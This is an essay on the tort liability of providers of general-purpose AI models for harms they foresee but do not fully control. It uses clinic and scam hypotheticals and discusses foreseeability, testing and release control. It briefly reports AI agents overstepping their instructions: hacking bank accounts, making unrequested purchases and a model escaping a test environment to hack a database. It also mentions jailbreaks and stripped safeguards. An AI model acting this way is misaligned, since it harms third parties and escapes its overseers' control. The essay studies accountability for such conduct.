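# Proportionate precautions by providers of general-purpose AI models against foreseeable harms they do not fully control

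## From model to harm: who is involved and what the law asks

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Its provider is the company that develops it and makes it available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. (American legal writing usually calls the company a "developer" and the model a "foundation model".) The same model may draft a contract for one customer and answer a patient's question for another, and the provider will usually know little about either use. When something goes wrong, the provider's conduct is one of several contributions, alongside those of the firm that built the product, the organisation that chose to rely on it, the user who entered the prompt, and perhaps a criminal who misused it.

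Tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), economics, ethics and a growing body of legislation all bear on what a provider should do about harms it can partly foresee but does not fully control. Precautions are steps that lower the chance or severity of harm, including withholding or limiting a release. A precaution is proportionate if its extent fits the harm it avoids, taking into account the burden on the provider and legitimate users.

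### The chain from provider to injured person

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a lawyer's account of how a model is built. The provider trains it on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well. Further training, or fine-tuning, adds particular skills and makes the model refuse certain requests. The provider then usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

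A downstream company then builds a product or service on a model that someone else made, often by writing its own system prompt, and sometimes by fine-tuning a copy on its own data or connecting the model to other software. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, that uses the finished product in its own work. The user comes next, followed by the injured person, who may be the user or someone who has never used the product. A third party is anyone whose conduct contributes to the harm, other than the provider and the injured person.

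One company can fill several of these roles. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that OpenAI both makes the GPT models and runs ChatGPT. Their map of the industry runs from chip makers to end users, and their term "application deployer" mostly refers to the company that builds the product. It is useful to distinguish the builder from the organisation that relies on the product, because they make different mistakes.

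How much a provider can still do after releasing a model depends heavily on how it released it. Most of the strongest models stay on the provider's own servers. Customers send text and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider can watch for suspicious patterns of use, ask customers to prove who they are, correct the model after release and cut off an account. A downstream company can fine-tune a copy through the API, but the provider keeps that copy too. Ramakrishnan thinks these protections are substantial but "decidedly imperfect", since users find wordings that get around them (jailbreaking).

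With an open-weight model, the provider publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download, run and alter them. A person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away. The provider cannot see this happening and cannot recall the model if it later discovers a flaw. Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model's inner workings, which server access mostly prevents, and they leave a few large companies with less control over the technology. Some arrangements fall between open weights and server access. For example, Anthropic gave one powerful recent model to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. If a provider guards its weights badly, thieves may copy them, and the result may be something like an open release.

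### Three routes to harm

Deliberate misuse is the most familiar route. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a company that releases a system without assessing its potential for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal then uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Ramakrishnan later gives a harder example, in which nothing is wrong with what the model does: it teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly point out that the ability that produces a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up money or passwords) also produces honest marketing copy.

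Harm can also occur without anyone intending it, when a model fails in a setting the provider did not choose. Ramakrishnan supposes that a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis as a result. He thinks the university may properly have to pay, but doubts that any court would make the provider pay as well unless the provider had some reason to expect the university to be careless. The provider's liability would then depend on what it knew about the university.

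The remaining route to harm is through AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software themselves. An agent can go beyond its instructions. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which a user tells a model to make money and it starts hacking bank accounts, which neither the user nor the provider intended. Real incidents range widely in seriousness. In early 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 of a user's money on eggs without being told to buy them. Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked another company's online database. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that such systems are legally difficult because neither their makers nor their deployers can entirely foresee what they will do. The July incident also shows that there is not always a third party to blame,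 because OpenAI was running the model itself.

These routes can overlap. For example, *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) separates cases where a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it from cases where it malfunctions. The two may look the same from the outside. For assigning responsibility, who else made a choice along the way usually matters more than which route the harm took.

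### Two invented cases

Two invented cases make the rules easier to follow. In both, the model runs on the provider's servers.

In the clinic case, a software firm builds an assistant for patients on a provider's model. The model's answers about medicines carry a warning that a health professional must check any dose. The firm removes the warning. A clinic then uses the assistant without checking its answers. The assistant states a wrong dose, and a patient receives it and is physically injured.

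In the scam case, fraudsters use a provider's model to write convincing messages to strangers. Some of the strangers believe the messages and lose the money they send. The model works as it does for any customer who wants a persuasive letter.

### What a negligence claim requires

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI providers under existing American law. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, made by judges case by case, so the details vary, but the outline is stable. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains, the person suing (the plaintiff) must show an injury of a kind the law recognises, then establish four things about the defendant: duty, breach, factual cause and proximate cause.

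Duty concerns whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any care. For bodily injury and property damage, van der Merwe and colleagues write that everyone owes reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The patient in the clinic case can therefore start a claim against the provider despite never having dealt with it. The victims in the scam case have a much weaker claim because they lost only money, and courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. On Ramakrishnan's reading, a duty to guard against such loss exists only in narrow circumstances. So the scam case may fail at this first step, before a court considers whether the provider was careless.

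Breach means the defendant did less than a reasonably careful person in its position would have. Courts look at expert opinion, safety statutes and what the rest of the industry does. An essay in the magazine Noema concludes from this that a court is unlikely to hold a provider liable when someone jailbreaks its model and runs a massive internet scam, if the provider has carried out the usual fine-tuning and testing. This would hold even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. Van der Merwe and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful for plaintiffs, and expect many courts to let at least some suits over misuse go ahead, with a jury then deciding whether the precautions were adequate. Both predictions could be right, since a plaintiff may well reach a jury and lose.

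Factual cause is usually a "but for" test: the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. A fraud victim would therefore have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the fraud, not just that the provider's model wrote the fraudulent message. This is difficult if the fraudsters could have used another tool or written the message themselves. More basically, the victim may never find out that AI played a part, let alone whose. In the clinic case, the records probably exist, and the argument would be about whether a better-designed warning would have changed what the firm and the clinic did.

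Proximate cause typically limits a defendant's liability to injuries it could reasonably have anticipated. In applying this limit, courts consider whether there was an intervening act, which is another person's conduct that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts now tend to hold that a third party's misuse ends the defendant's liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. They add that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, which makes the test less predictable than it sounds.

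Even the place of foreseeability in negligence law is unsettled. The Third Restatement, a non-binding summary of tort law adopted by the American Law Institute in 2010, treats foreseeability as part of breach and excludes it from duty. It also replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" (Steenson, 2023). Whether foreseeability belongs to duty or breach matters to providers because judges generally decide duty and can dismiss a case early on that ground, while juries normally decide breach.

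### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. One version covers abnormally dangerous activities, which LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes as unusual activities that carry a high risk even when people conduct them carefully. Storing explosives in a town is a standard example. Van der Merwe and colleagues think building very powerful AI could conceivably qualify, but courts seldom add activities to this category and typically refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous thing has left its control. That refusal would be a serious obstacle for a plaintiff harmed by an open-weight model.

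Product liability is the more promising alternative for plaintiffs. A commercial seller is liable if its product was defective at the time of sale and the defect caused the injury, and the plaintiff need not prove that the seller was careless. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, finds this attractive because the court examines defects in the product, whereas a negligence case would have to reconstruct a company's often opaque practices. The doctrine is known as strict liability, though in most states it mixes strict rules with others that look much like negligence. It is still unclear whether a model is a product at all. When Ramakrishnan wrote, no state court had clearly settled whether software counts as a product or a service.

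The choice of rule matters less in the invented cases than one might expect. In the clinic case, the provider would say that it released its model with a warning, and that any defect arose when the software firm removed it. In the scam case, a defect is hard to find because the model wrote good prose on request. Only a general strict liability, under which a provider pays for any harm its model helps to cause, would easily cover both cases. Ramakrishnan argues that virtually every court would reject such a rule, and that it would discourage providers from offering useful abilities to anyone. His example of the beginner who learns to program makes the claim about courts easy to believe. The claim about providers is a prediction of how companies would behave, and scholars who favour strict liability weigh it differently.

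### Rules before harm, liability after it

The doctrines above apply once someone has suffered harm. Legislators can also act earlier, by requiring a licence, tests before release or limits on what a model can do. Curl and Rozenshtein place tort liability somewhere in between, since it compensates past victims and its threat also makes companies more careful. Rules in advance are most useful where harm is irreversible or very fast, but they require someone to predict the harm, which is particularly hard for a technology with so many uses. Liability lets courts learn from real cases, but people are injured in the meantime and must then find a lawyer.

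Courts also cannot make a company pay more than it has, so the prospect of damages gives it too little reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Partly for this reason, van der Merwe and colleagues, who want both regulation and tort law, say they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. The two also interact. A provider that breaks a safety rule gives the plaintiff strong evidence of negligence, but obeying the rule does not normally guarantee that a court will find its care sufficient.

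American courts have had little chance to decide these questions for general-purpose models. When the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project began in 2024, its leader, the law professor Mark Geistfeld, said there was not yet enough case law to restate. (Ramakrishnan now works on that project too, so agreement between it and his articles is not independent support.) Suits have since been filed, and Ramakrishnan lists a dozen against OpenAI, X.AI and the chatbot company Character Technologies. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of them. In the OpenAI suits, however, OpenAI both made the model and ran the chatbot. A ruling there could leave most of the clinic case undecided, because that case depends on what a separate firm and a separate clinic did.

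Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that liability should arise only from specific applications designed for particular customers, never from the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that providers owe nothing for enabling misuse indefensible. Ng's position is most appealing in the case of a single accident, because the provider did not remove the warning, neglect to check the dose or send the fraudulent messages. Curl and Rozenshtein accept that it may be unfair to blame the makers of an open model for one failure among the hundreds of applications that contain it. The position looks weaker when those applications are considered together, because a flaw in the model can appear in every one of them and each downstream company can at best patch its own. Although the provider is rarely the last to act, its choices about training, safeguards and release affect every later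 use.

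## What a provider can reasonably foresee

A harm is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the provider's position would expect that kind of harm might happen. A provider therefore cannot escape the standard by never having thought about the matter. In the clinic case, the patient has to show only that someone doing the job carefully would have foreseen that kind of danger, even if nobody at the provider pictured a clinic using an assistant without its warning. EU legislation defines foreseeable misuse separately, for its own purposes.

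A provider can foresee a harm without being able to predict exactly who will cause it or when. For example, it may have good reason to expect that some customers will build careless medical products without knowing which ones will. Foreseeability also doesn't require actual knowledge. Proof that the provider's staff knew of a risk helps a plaintiff and can expose the provider to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish), but a plaintiff can win an ordinary negligence case without it. A harm must be more than merely possible to count as foreseeable, because a careful person does not guard against everything they can imagine, and almost anything could follow from releasing a system that answers questions on every subject.

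### Duty, breach and proximate cause

American courts may consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case, for a different purpose at each. One of these stages is duty, which is a question for the judge. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a bystander some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because she stood outside the zone of foreseeable danger. The dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care generally, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause.

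American states still disagree about the role of foreseeability in the duty of care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) relies on a 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, who found that the great majority of state courts treat foreseeability as part of duty. Most of these courts look closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and only a handful consistently ask more broadly whether the defendant's conduct created some general range of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from duty, and a few other states have done the same since the survey.

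At the breach stage, the jury considers how likely an injury was, how bad it could have been and what the defendant could have done about it. The exact injury that occurred does not matter at this stage. Cardi's example is two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers. In the clinic case, the jury would consider how often firms remove warnings, how much damage a wrong dose can do and what the provider could have done to make either less likely. It should judge all this by what the provider knew or should have known at the time, which is difficult once everyone in the courtroom knows the outcome.

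To decide proximate cause, the jury looks back from the injury and asks whether it was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant foreseeably created. A claim can fail this test because the injury was of an unexpected type, came about through an unexpected chain of events, or happened to someone outside the zone of danger. But courts sometimes accept an unlikely chain of events. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

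The patient in the clinic case would do fairly well on this test, since the provider's warning was meant to prevent physical injury from a wrong dose. Whether the firm's removal of the warning ends the provider's responsibility is a separate question. In the scam case, the provider could hardly claim that fraud was unforeseeable, because it is such a familiar use of persuasive writing. The victims' main obstacles are that their loss is purely financial and that they would have to prove factual cause.

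### How broadly to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how people describe it. "An AI model hurts somebody" is foreseeable to anyone who follows the news. "A medical product gives wrong advice and a patient acts on it" is foreseeable to any provider that allows customers to build medical products. "A software firm removes a warning, and then a clinic fails to check the answer" takes more thought to foresee. Nobody could have foreseen that this assistant would misstate the dose of this drug to this patient in reply to this question. All four descriptions fit the clinic case, so the patient's lawyer will prefer the broad ones and the provider's lawyer the narrow ones.

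American law has no formula for choosing between these descriptions. Lior points out that the Third Restatement leaves the choice to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. One sensible approach is to ask which description would have helped a careful provider choose a precaution. The narrowest would not have helped, but the two in the middle suggest specific steps, such as testing the model on questions about doses or requiring medical customers to keep the warning. This approach is not a settled legal rule, but it fits the usual reason for requiring foreseeability, which is that people cannot take precautions against a risk they have no reason to suspect.

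Several scholars favour describing the foreseeable harm fairly broadly in AI cases. On Abungu's account, Herbosch thinks a developer can be liable as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch wants targeted refinements to tort law rather than an overhaul, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would move some cases into product liability. In a proposal about proximate cause, the law professor Gabriel Weil similarly argues that courts should hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise.

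Lior argues for describing foreseeable risks broadly, mainly in cases of alignment failure, where a system pursues goals other than the ones people gave it. Companies know that such failures happen but can rarely predict what form the next one will take. If courts required a specific prediction, companies could use the alignment problem as a complete excuse. Lior considers a broad description fair because companies sell the systems despite knowing that such failures happen, and thinks the existing doctrine of proximate cause already allows it.

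Lior and Weil disagree about which cases are difficult. Lior expects few problems with misuse, while Weil thinks misuse by malicious people creates real uncertainty. They probably differ partly because Lior is thinking of a claim against the malicious person, who plainly foresaw the harm, rather than against the provider, who may not have. Lior also thinks malfunctions are easy cases because the damage they cause is usually of an expected kind. That is true of the wrong dose, but less clearly true of the removal of the warning.

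Lior goes too far in claiming that catastrophic risk from AI is certainly foreseeable. The claim rests on the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources to do so. There may be good evidence for such risks, but a thought experiment is not enough to make them foreseeable. If it were, anything possible would count as foreseeable.

### Abungu's argument that opacity is no excuse

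Some scholars doubt that foreseeability is a workable test for harms caused by AI. Yavar Bathaee argues that AI models find patterns no human can visualise and reach solutions no human would think of. If the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, it seems odd to expect a "reasonable person" to foresee it. Others add that when a system acts with little supervision, its unexpected behaviour may break the causal link between any human mistake and the injury.

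Abungu thinks this gets the matter backwards. The argument concerns personal injury caused by AI agents that can carry out many steps with little or no human oversight, and it runs as follows:

1. Every engineer decides what to leave out of a design. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from.
2. The opacity and independence of AI agents result from decisions of this kind. Developers choose huge neural networks over simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model work out how to earn it.
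3. Developers make these choices because they get more accurate and commercially successful systems, and they accept in exchange that they will understand and control them less.
4. It would be unfair to let developers defend themselves by pointing to unpredictability that they created. Courts have already shifted the burden of proof in some cases where the defendant's own conduct left the plaintiff without evidence.
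5. Tort law gives people's bodies and minds more protection than purely financial interests, so the case for helping plaintiffs is strongest when they have suffered personal injury.

Abungu concludes that courts should relax the foreseeability requirement where it stands in the way of such plaintiffs.

The claim that opacity is a choice is the easiest to attack. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose model out of decision trees, so a provider must choose between an opaque model and no general-purpose model. Abungu nearly concedes this by saying that these design choices are the reason the technology works as it does. The argument can still hold, because someone who knowingly accepts a risk for profit may owe something to anyone injured as a result, even if there was no safer way to make the same profit. But the argument no longer shows that the provider could have made its model predictable.

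Abungu also considers the reply that companies spend a great deal on interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and answers that they treat it as secondary to performance. Companies might also argue that the whole industry builds models the same way, but Abungu rightly notes that courts can find an entire industry's custom careless. A harder problem is that the fairness argument also seems to apply to the software firm in the clinic case, which chose to build on an opaque system, and to the clinic, which chose to rely on it, although neither had a say in how the model works.

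Providers may rarely use the excuse in practice. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer sued over its model's dangerous misbehaviour argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks arguing that the behaviour was unavoidable would invite punitive damages, because the company would in effect be admitting that it released something it could not make safe. But the early cases mostly involve companies that ran their own chatbots. A provider further from the injury, as in the clinic case, might find the excuse more tempting.

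### What Abungu would change

Under the proposal, courts would keep the existing rules where these already favour plaintiffs, as in Oregon, where judges effectively presume a duty. They would also keep the detailed, fact-based inquiry into breach and proximate cause. The main change is to duty, where courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed.

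Abungu's rule would matter most in states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of each case before recognising a duty. Abungu imagines a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under New York's present approach, the developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between its agent and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer would have anticipated. A judge might accept this and end the case before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the family would pass the duty stage because a malfunctioning agent had caused a personal injury. They would still have to persuade a jury that the developer was careless and that the death was a foreseeable result.

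Courts in Iowa and Nebraska take a middle course, presuming a duty but allowing themselves to set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. Under that standard, a developer could not avoid the duty by arguing that AI generally benefits healthcare.

Abungu's proposal affects who gets to a jury, while Weil's applies later and could affect who wins. Neither hypothetical case clearly falls within Abungu's rule. The scam victims suffered no personal injury, and the clinic's assistant is probably not autonomous enough because it only answers questions. But the reasoning about opacity would apply equally to the assistant, and a court that accepted it might extend the rule beyond agents.

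### Whether everything becomes foreseeable

The obvious objection is that "misuse, misalignment or malfunction" covers nearly every way in which an AI agent could hurt someone, so at the duty stage foreseeability would exclude only harm other than personal injury. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating have criticised duties of this sort in general terms, arguing that it is unreasonable to demand that people prevent injuries whether or not they could foresee them. Such a demand is also unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people cannot avoid what they cannot anticipate.

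Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages, where the developer could win. Easier access to the courts also has some value for injured people, even if it prevents no accidents. Developers facing suits over surprising failures might take general precautions, such as using more transparent models where they can.

The first reply is mostly convincing about who would finally pay, but it leaves out the years a company spends handing over documents and paying lawyers even when it wins before a jury. Ramakrishnan worries about this for models whose abilities help many people and a few criminals. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many of these claims early, sometimes by ruling that there was no duty. This is nearly the opposite of what Abungu advises. The two are closer on malfunctions, because Ramakrishnan doubts that many courts would keep a case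 from the jury when a model has encouraged a child's suicide or stolen someone's property. Abungu may therefore be wrong to put misuse and malfunction under one rule.

If a provider knew only that something might go badly wrong, perhaps the only matching precaution was to delay or withhold the model. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks negligence law has little to offer in such cases, because a court can't point to a specific safety measure that was missing. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a longer article, Weil likewise counts the need to prove negligence as a failing of current law and would rely more on strict liability.

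Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, a provider need not have foreseen the particular failure if it had reason to think the overall risk was unreasonably large. A broad description of the harm can therefore sometimes be enough, but not every accident leads to liability. Someone still has to show how large the risk was, and the provider usually has most of the evidence.

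### Foresight depends on testing

Testing is the main way a careful provider learns what its model may do. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the companies best placed to test models have too little reason to do so thoroughly, and that nobody else can easily do it instead.

Ordinary people are poor at foreseeing what AI will do because their expectations come from dealing with other people, and AI systems make mistakes that people would not. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed very good at recognising wolves but had learned to recognise snow, which appeared in most of its training photographs of wolves. In another case, a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian because it did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

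Developers train chatbots partly on ratings from human reviewers, who filter out obvious falsehoods but may reward a false answer that sounds credible. A patient who reads a wrong but confidently worded dose therefore gets no hint of the error. Rane concludes that users should not have to foresee AI behaviour, and that the companies creating the systems should investigate it and publish what they find.

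The legal standard already deals with part of this problem. A provider is responsible for what it should have known, so careless testing does not excuse it. But the plaintiff must still show what a careful test would have revealed, which may be hard if nobody ran one. Rane therefore proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable, and that AI should not make decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people. A company could rebut these presumptions with published studies of the model's behaviour, independent tests, and data and code that others can check. It would also need a new review whenever someone used the model for a purpose it was not tested for.

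Testing on a representative sample of uses would work best for something like a self-driving car, whose use is known in advance. Nobody can test a general-purpose model this way before release, because customers are still inventing uses for it. A provider can test common and dangerous uses, including questions about medicines, and a software firm can test its own product. The review of new uses might have caught the problem in the clinic case if the firm that changed the product had been responsible for it.

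Rane also overstates how secretive the companies are. Rane writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no tests of how their chatbots could go wrong. But in a November 2025 court filing that Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI relied on a safety scorecard it had published. It is fairer to ask whether companies publish enough and test for the right things.

### The penalty on candour

A company that looks for risks and talks about them also creates evidence that it foresaw them. The Axios journalists VandeHei and Allen wrote in October 2026 that no industry has documented its own foreseeable risks as loudly as AI. In *Behind the Curtain* (2026), they imagine a plaintiff's lawyer reading the public warnings of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to a jury. They predict that company lawyers will therefore push for less candour, and it is easy to see why a lawyer would give that advice.

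The more specific a document is, the more it helps a plaintiff. A chief executive's warning that AI could be catastrophic is weak evidence about drug doses. An internal evaluation showing that the model often gets doses wrong is much more damaging, and a report that another patient was injured in the same way is worse still. Such documents can show that the provider knew of the danger, when otherwise the patient could argue only that it should have known. Unfortunately, they are also the documents most useful for preventing the next injury. Liability therefore penalises candour in evaluations and incident reports more than in speeches.

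Ramakrishnan develops this into a general criticism of tort liability. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look too hard for faults in their products. The prospect of a lawsuit gives them another, because an investigation may produce evidence that the product caused an injury and that the company knew it might. Similar incentives appear in litigation over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan thinks they are especially worrying in AI because society depends heavily on AI companies to discover the risks. He also thinks regulators put less pressure on AI companies to test and disclose than on makers of chemicals or cars.

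The difficulty of proving causation can affect how a company releases a model. If criminals misuse a model on the provider's servers, the provider's logs may record what happened, but if they misuse an open-weight model, the victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. A company that thinks only about avoiding proof of causation has some reason to prefer the riskier form of release. Under negligence, it must weigh this against the danger that a jury will find the release careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would remove that deterrent, and that evidence of bad conduct would still increase the damages.

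But records of careful work can also help a defendant. VandeHei and Allen acknowledge that AI companies will present their warnings and efforts to reduce harm as signs of responsibility. In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, both sides point to the model's safety testing. His family's complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection in court, which helps people inside the company argue for caution.

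Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the company expects to find. Testing is attractive when the company expects to be reassured, or to find a fault it can easily fix and so have a record of responding promptly. Testing is least attractive when it is likely to reveal a serious fault that the company cannot fix without delaying a profitable model, which is also when outsiders most need the information. This argument is based on incentives and is not evidence of whether, or how often, AI companies actually avoid such tests.

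### Making it safer to look

To discourage developers from remaining ignorant of risks, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a tort suit and had not employed competent, independent evaluators to look for risks of the relevant kind. They could do the same to a developer that failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay personally if their company had not used outside evaluators.

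Outside testing only helps if the testers are independent. Ramakrishnan notes that many leading evaluation groups were founded by former employees of the companies they test, and thinks many of their experts probably still have a financial stake in those companies. The groups also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. A legal right of access would at least remove that dependence.

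Courts could do something similar through the rules of evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. He mainly wants to spare such plaintiffs the cost and effort of proving a breach, but he says the rule should also help those who cannot find the necessary experts. The rule would also make it risky for a provider to have no testing records, because the provider would have little to show the jury in its defence.

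Protected reporting takes the opposite approach by reducing the legal risk of disclosure. Rane suggests safe harbours, or limited legal protection, for companies that make a special effort to share information about dangerous behaviour, though only in extraordinary or low-risk cases. It is difficult to protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. A legislature might, for instance, bar plaintiffs from using an incident report as proof of fault but let them prove the same facts in other ways. This could still weaken the case of an injured patient whose best evidence was the report.

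Ramakrishnan doubts that adjusting liability will be enough, because every form of liability gives companies some reason not to look for risks. He wants legislation that requires the most advanced developers to investigate their models' risks and gives independent people the power to check before anyone is hurt. A provider would breach such a law by skipping a required test, whatever the test might have shown.

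## What a provider can control or influence

Foreseeing a harm is of little use to a provider that can do nothing about it. Many decisions affect whether a model causes harm, and a provider may have complete control over one, some influence over another and none over a third. People often overlook this and talk as if a provider controls its model completely until release and not at all afterwards. Even when a provider controls a decision, it may not fully control the results. It decides what goes into training, for example, but can't fully determine how the finished model will behave.

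### From training to contract

A provider has the most freedom before anyone else has the model. It chooses the training data, the abilities to develop and the requests the model should refuse, and it can decide not to build the model it first planned. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) suggests that a company unsure whether it can train a safe model at the intended scale could train a smaller or weaker one.

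At release, the provider chooses who gets the model and in what form. The OECD describes a range from closed systems through staged release to weights that anyone can download, and suggests widening access gradually as evidence about risks comes in. The order matters because a provider can publish the weights of a model it already serves, but cannot take them back afterwards.

When a model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can limit how many answers a customer gets per hour, filter dangerous requests and set certain answers in advance. It can also monitor how people use the model. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, among 250,000 conversations from a single week, about one in 50,000 contained requests that broke the company's election rules. A person reading a few hundred conversations would probably have found none, so such monitoring depends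 on software that can process all of them.

The provider can also suspend a model. The OECD wants strict standards for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing harm, with extensive testing first and, ideally, outsiders involved. If no fix is good enough, the provider should look for an alternative, such as retiring the model.

Contracts cover some things that technical measures miss. A provider can forbid certain uses, or require customers to show how they test their products. In the clinic case, the provider could have made the software firm's access conditional on the warning and checked the assistant from time to time. Such a term does little if nobody checks compliance, and a provider with thousands of customers cannot check them all equally. The OECD suggests flagging potentially high-risk sales for closer investigation and letting the others proceed.

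A provider's control over a model after release depends largely on whose machines run it. The provider can serve the model itself, publish the weights, or license a copy to a downstream company that runs it under a contract.

| What the provider can do after release | Model on the provider's servers | Copy licensed to a downstream company | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who has access | Accepts or refuses each customer, but often not the customer's own users | Chooses the company, which chooses its own customers | Has no practical choice once copies circulate |
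| See how people use the model | Can monitor requests and answers, within the limits of privacy law and its contracts | Sees what the company reports or lets it inspect | Relies on public reports and outside research |
| Keep safeguards working | Can run filters that customers cannot remove | Can forbid removal, but may be unable to prevent it | Cannot stop anyone from removing them |
| Correct a fault | Can update the model for everyone | Can supply a new version, which the company must install | Can publish a new version, while old copies remain in use |
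| Stop a harmful use | Can close an account or suspend the model | Can end the licence and withhold updates, but may need a court to enforce this | Can stop distributing the model, but cannot recall copies |

An open-weight model may come with a licence that prohibits harmful uses. The OECD warns that enforcing such terms may be difficult for fully downloadable systems, and a fraudster is unlikely to read them. (EU law gives a "manufacturer's control" a legal meaning of its own, which need not match these practical differences.)

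### "No control, therefore no responsibility"

A provider might argue that it has no responsibility for what happens after release:

1. After release, the provider does not control what other people do with its model.
2. Nobody is responsible for what they do not control.
3. The provider is therefore not responsible for harm that other people do with its model.

The first premise is true if control means the power to determine what other people do. In that sense it is just as true of a model the provider runs on its own servers, since the provider cannot make a clinic check a dose, and of almost every company that sells anything. If control means the power to make harm less likely, the premise is false for a model on the provider's servers, partly true for a licensed model and close to true for a model with open weights.

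The second premise, by contrast, sounds right in the weaker sense of "control", because blaming a provider for something it could do nothing about would be unfair. In the stricter sense, it would excuse a parent who leaves a loaded gun within a child's reach, because the parent does not control the child. For served models, then, the argument works only if "control" changes meaning between the premises.

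The argument from lack of control is stronger for open weights, because the provider can do very little after publishing them. But the provider chooses to give up that control, and can foresee that some people will train the safeguards away. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having set out exhausted.

According to this reply, the provider is answerable for the decision to release the model, but not for everything that follows. Unlike the exhausted driver's decision to set out, publishing a model's weights may have been the right choice. That depends on the harm the provider could foresee, how much the model added to what people could already do, and the good an open release would do.

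Open weights can do considerable good. They help outside researchers, spread power over the technology, and let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. A university can keep using the exact version it tested, whereas a provider may change or withdraw a model it hosts at any time. If giving up control were a fault in itself, even the open release of a harmless model would be unacceptable.

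The independence of downstream companies matters for served models too. A provider held responsible for every misuse would have to monitor its customers, approve their products and cut off those it distrusts, even though some of them compete with it. A software firm that specialises in medicine may also know better than the provider what an assistant for patients should say. If the firm wants to make that decision, it should expect to be held responsible for it. These are good reasons to limit how closely a provider supervises its customers, but much weaker excuses for a flaw the provider built into the model or a danger it already knows about.

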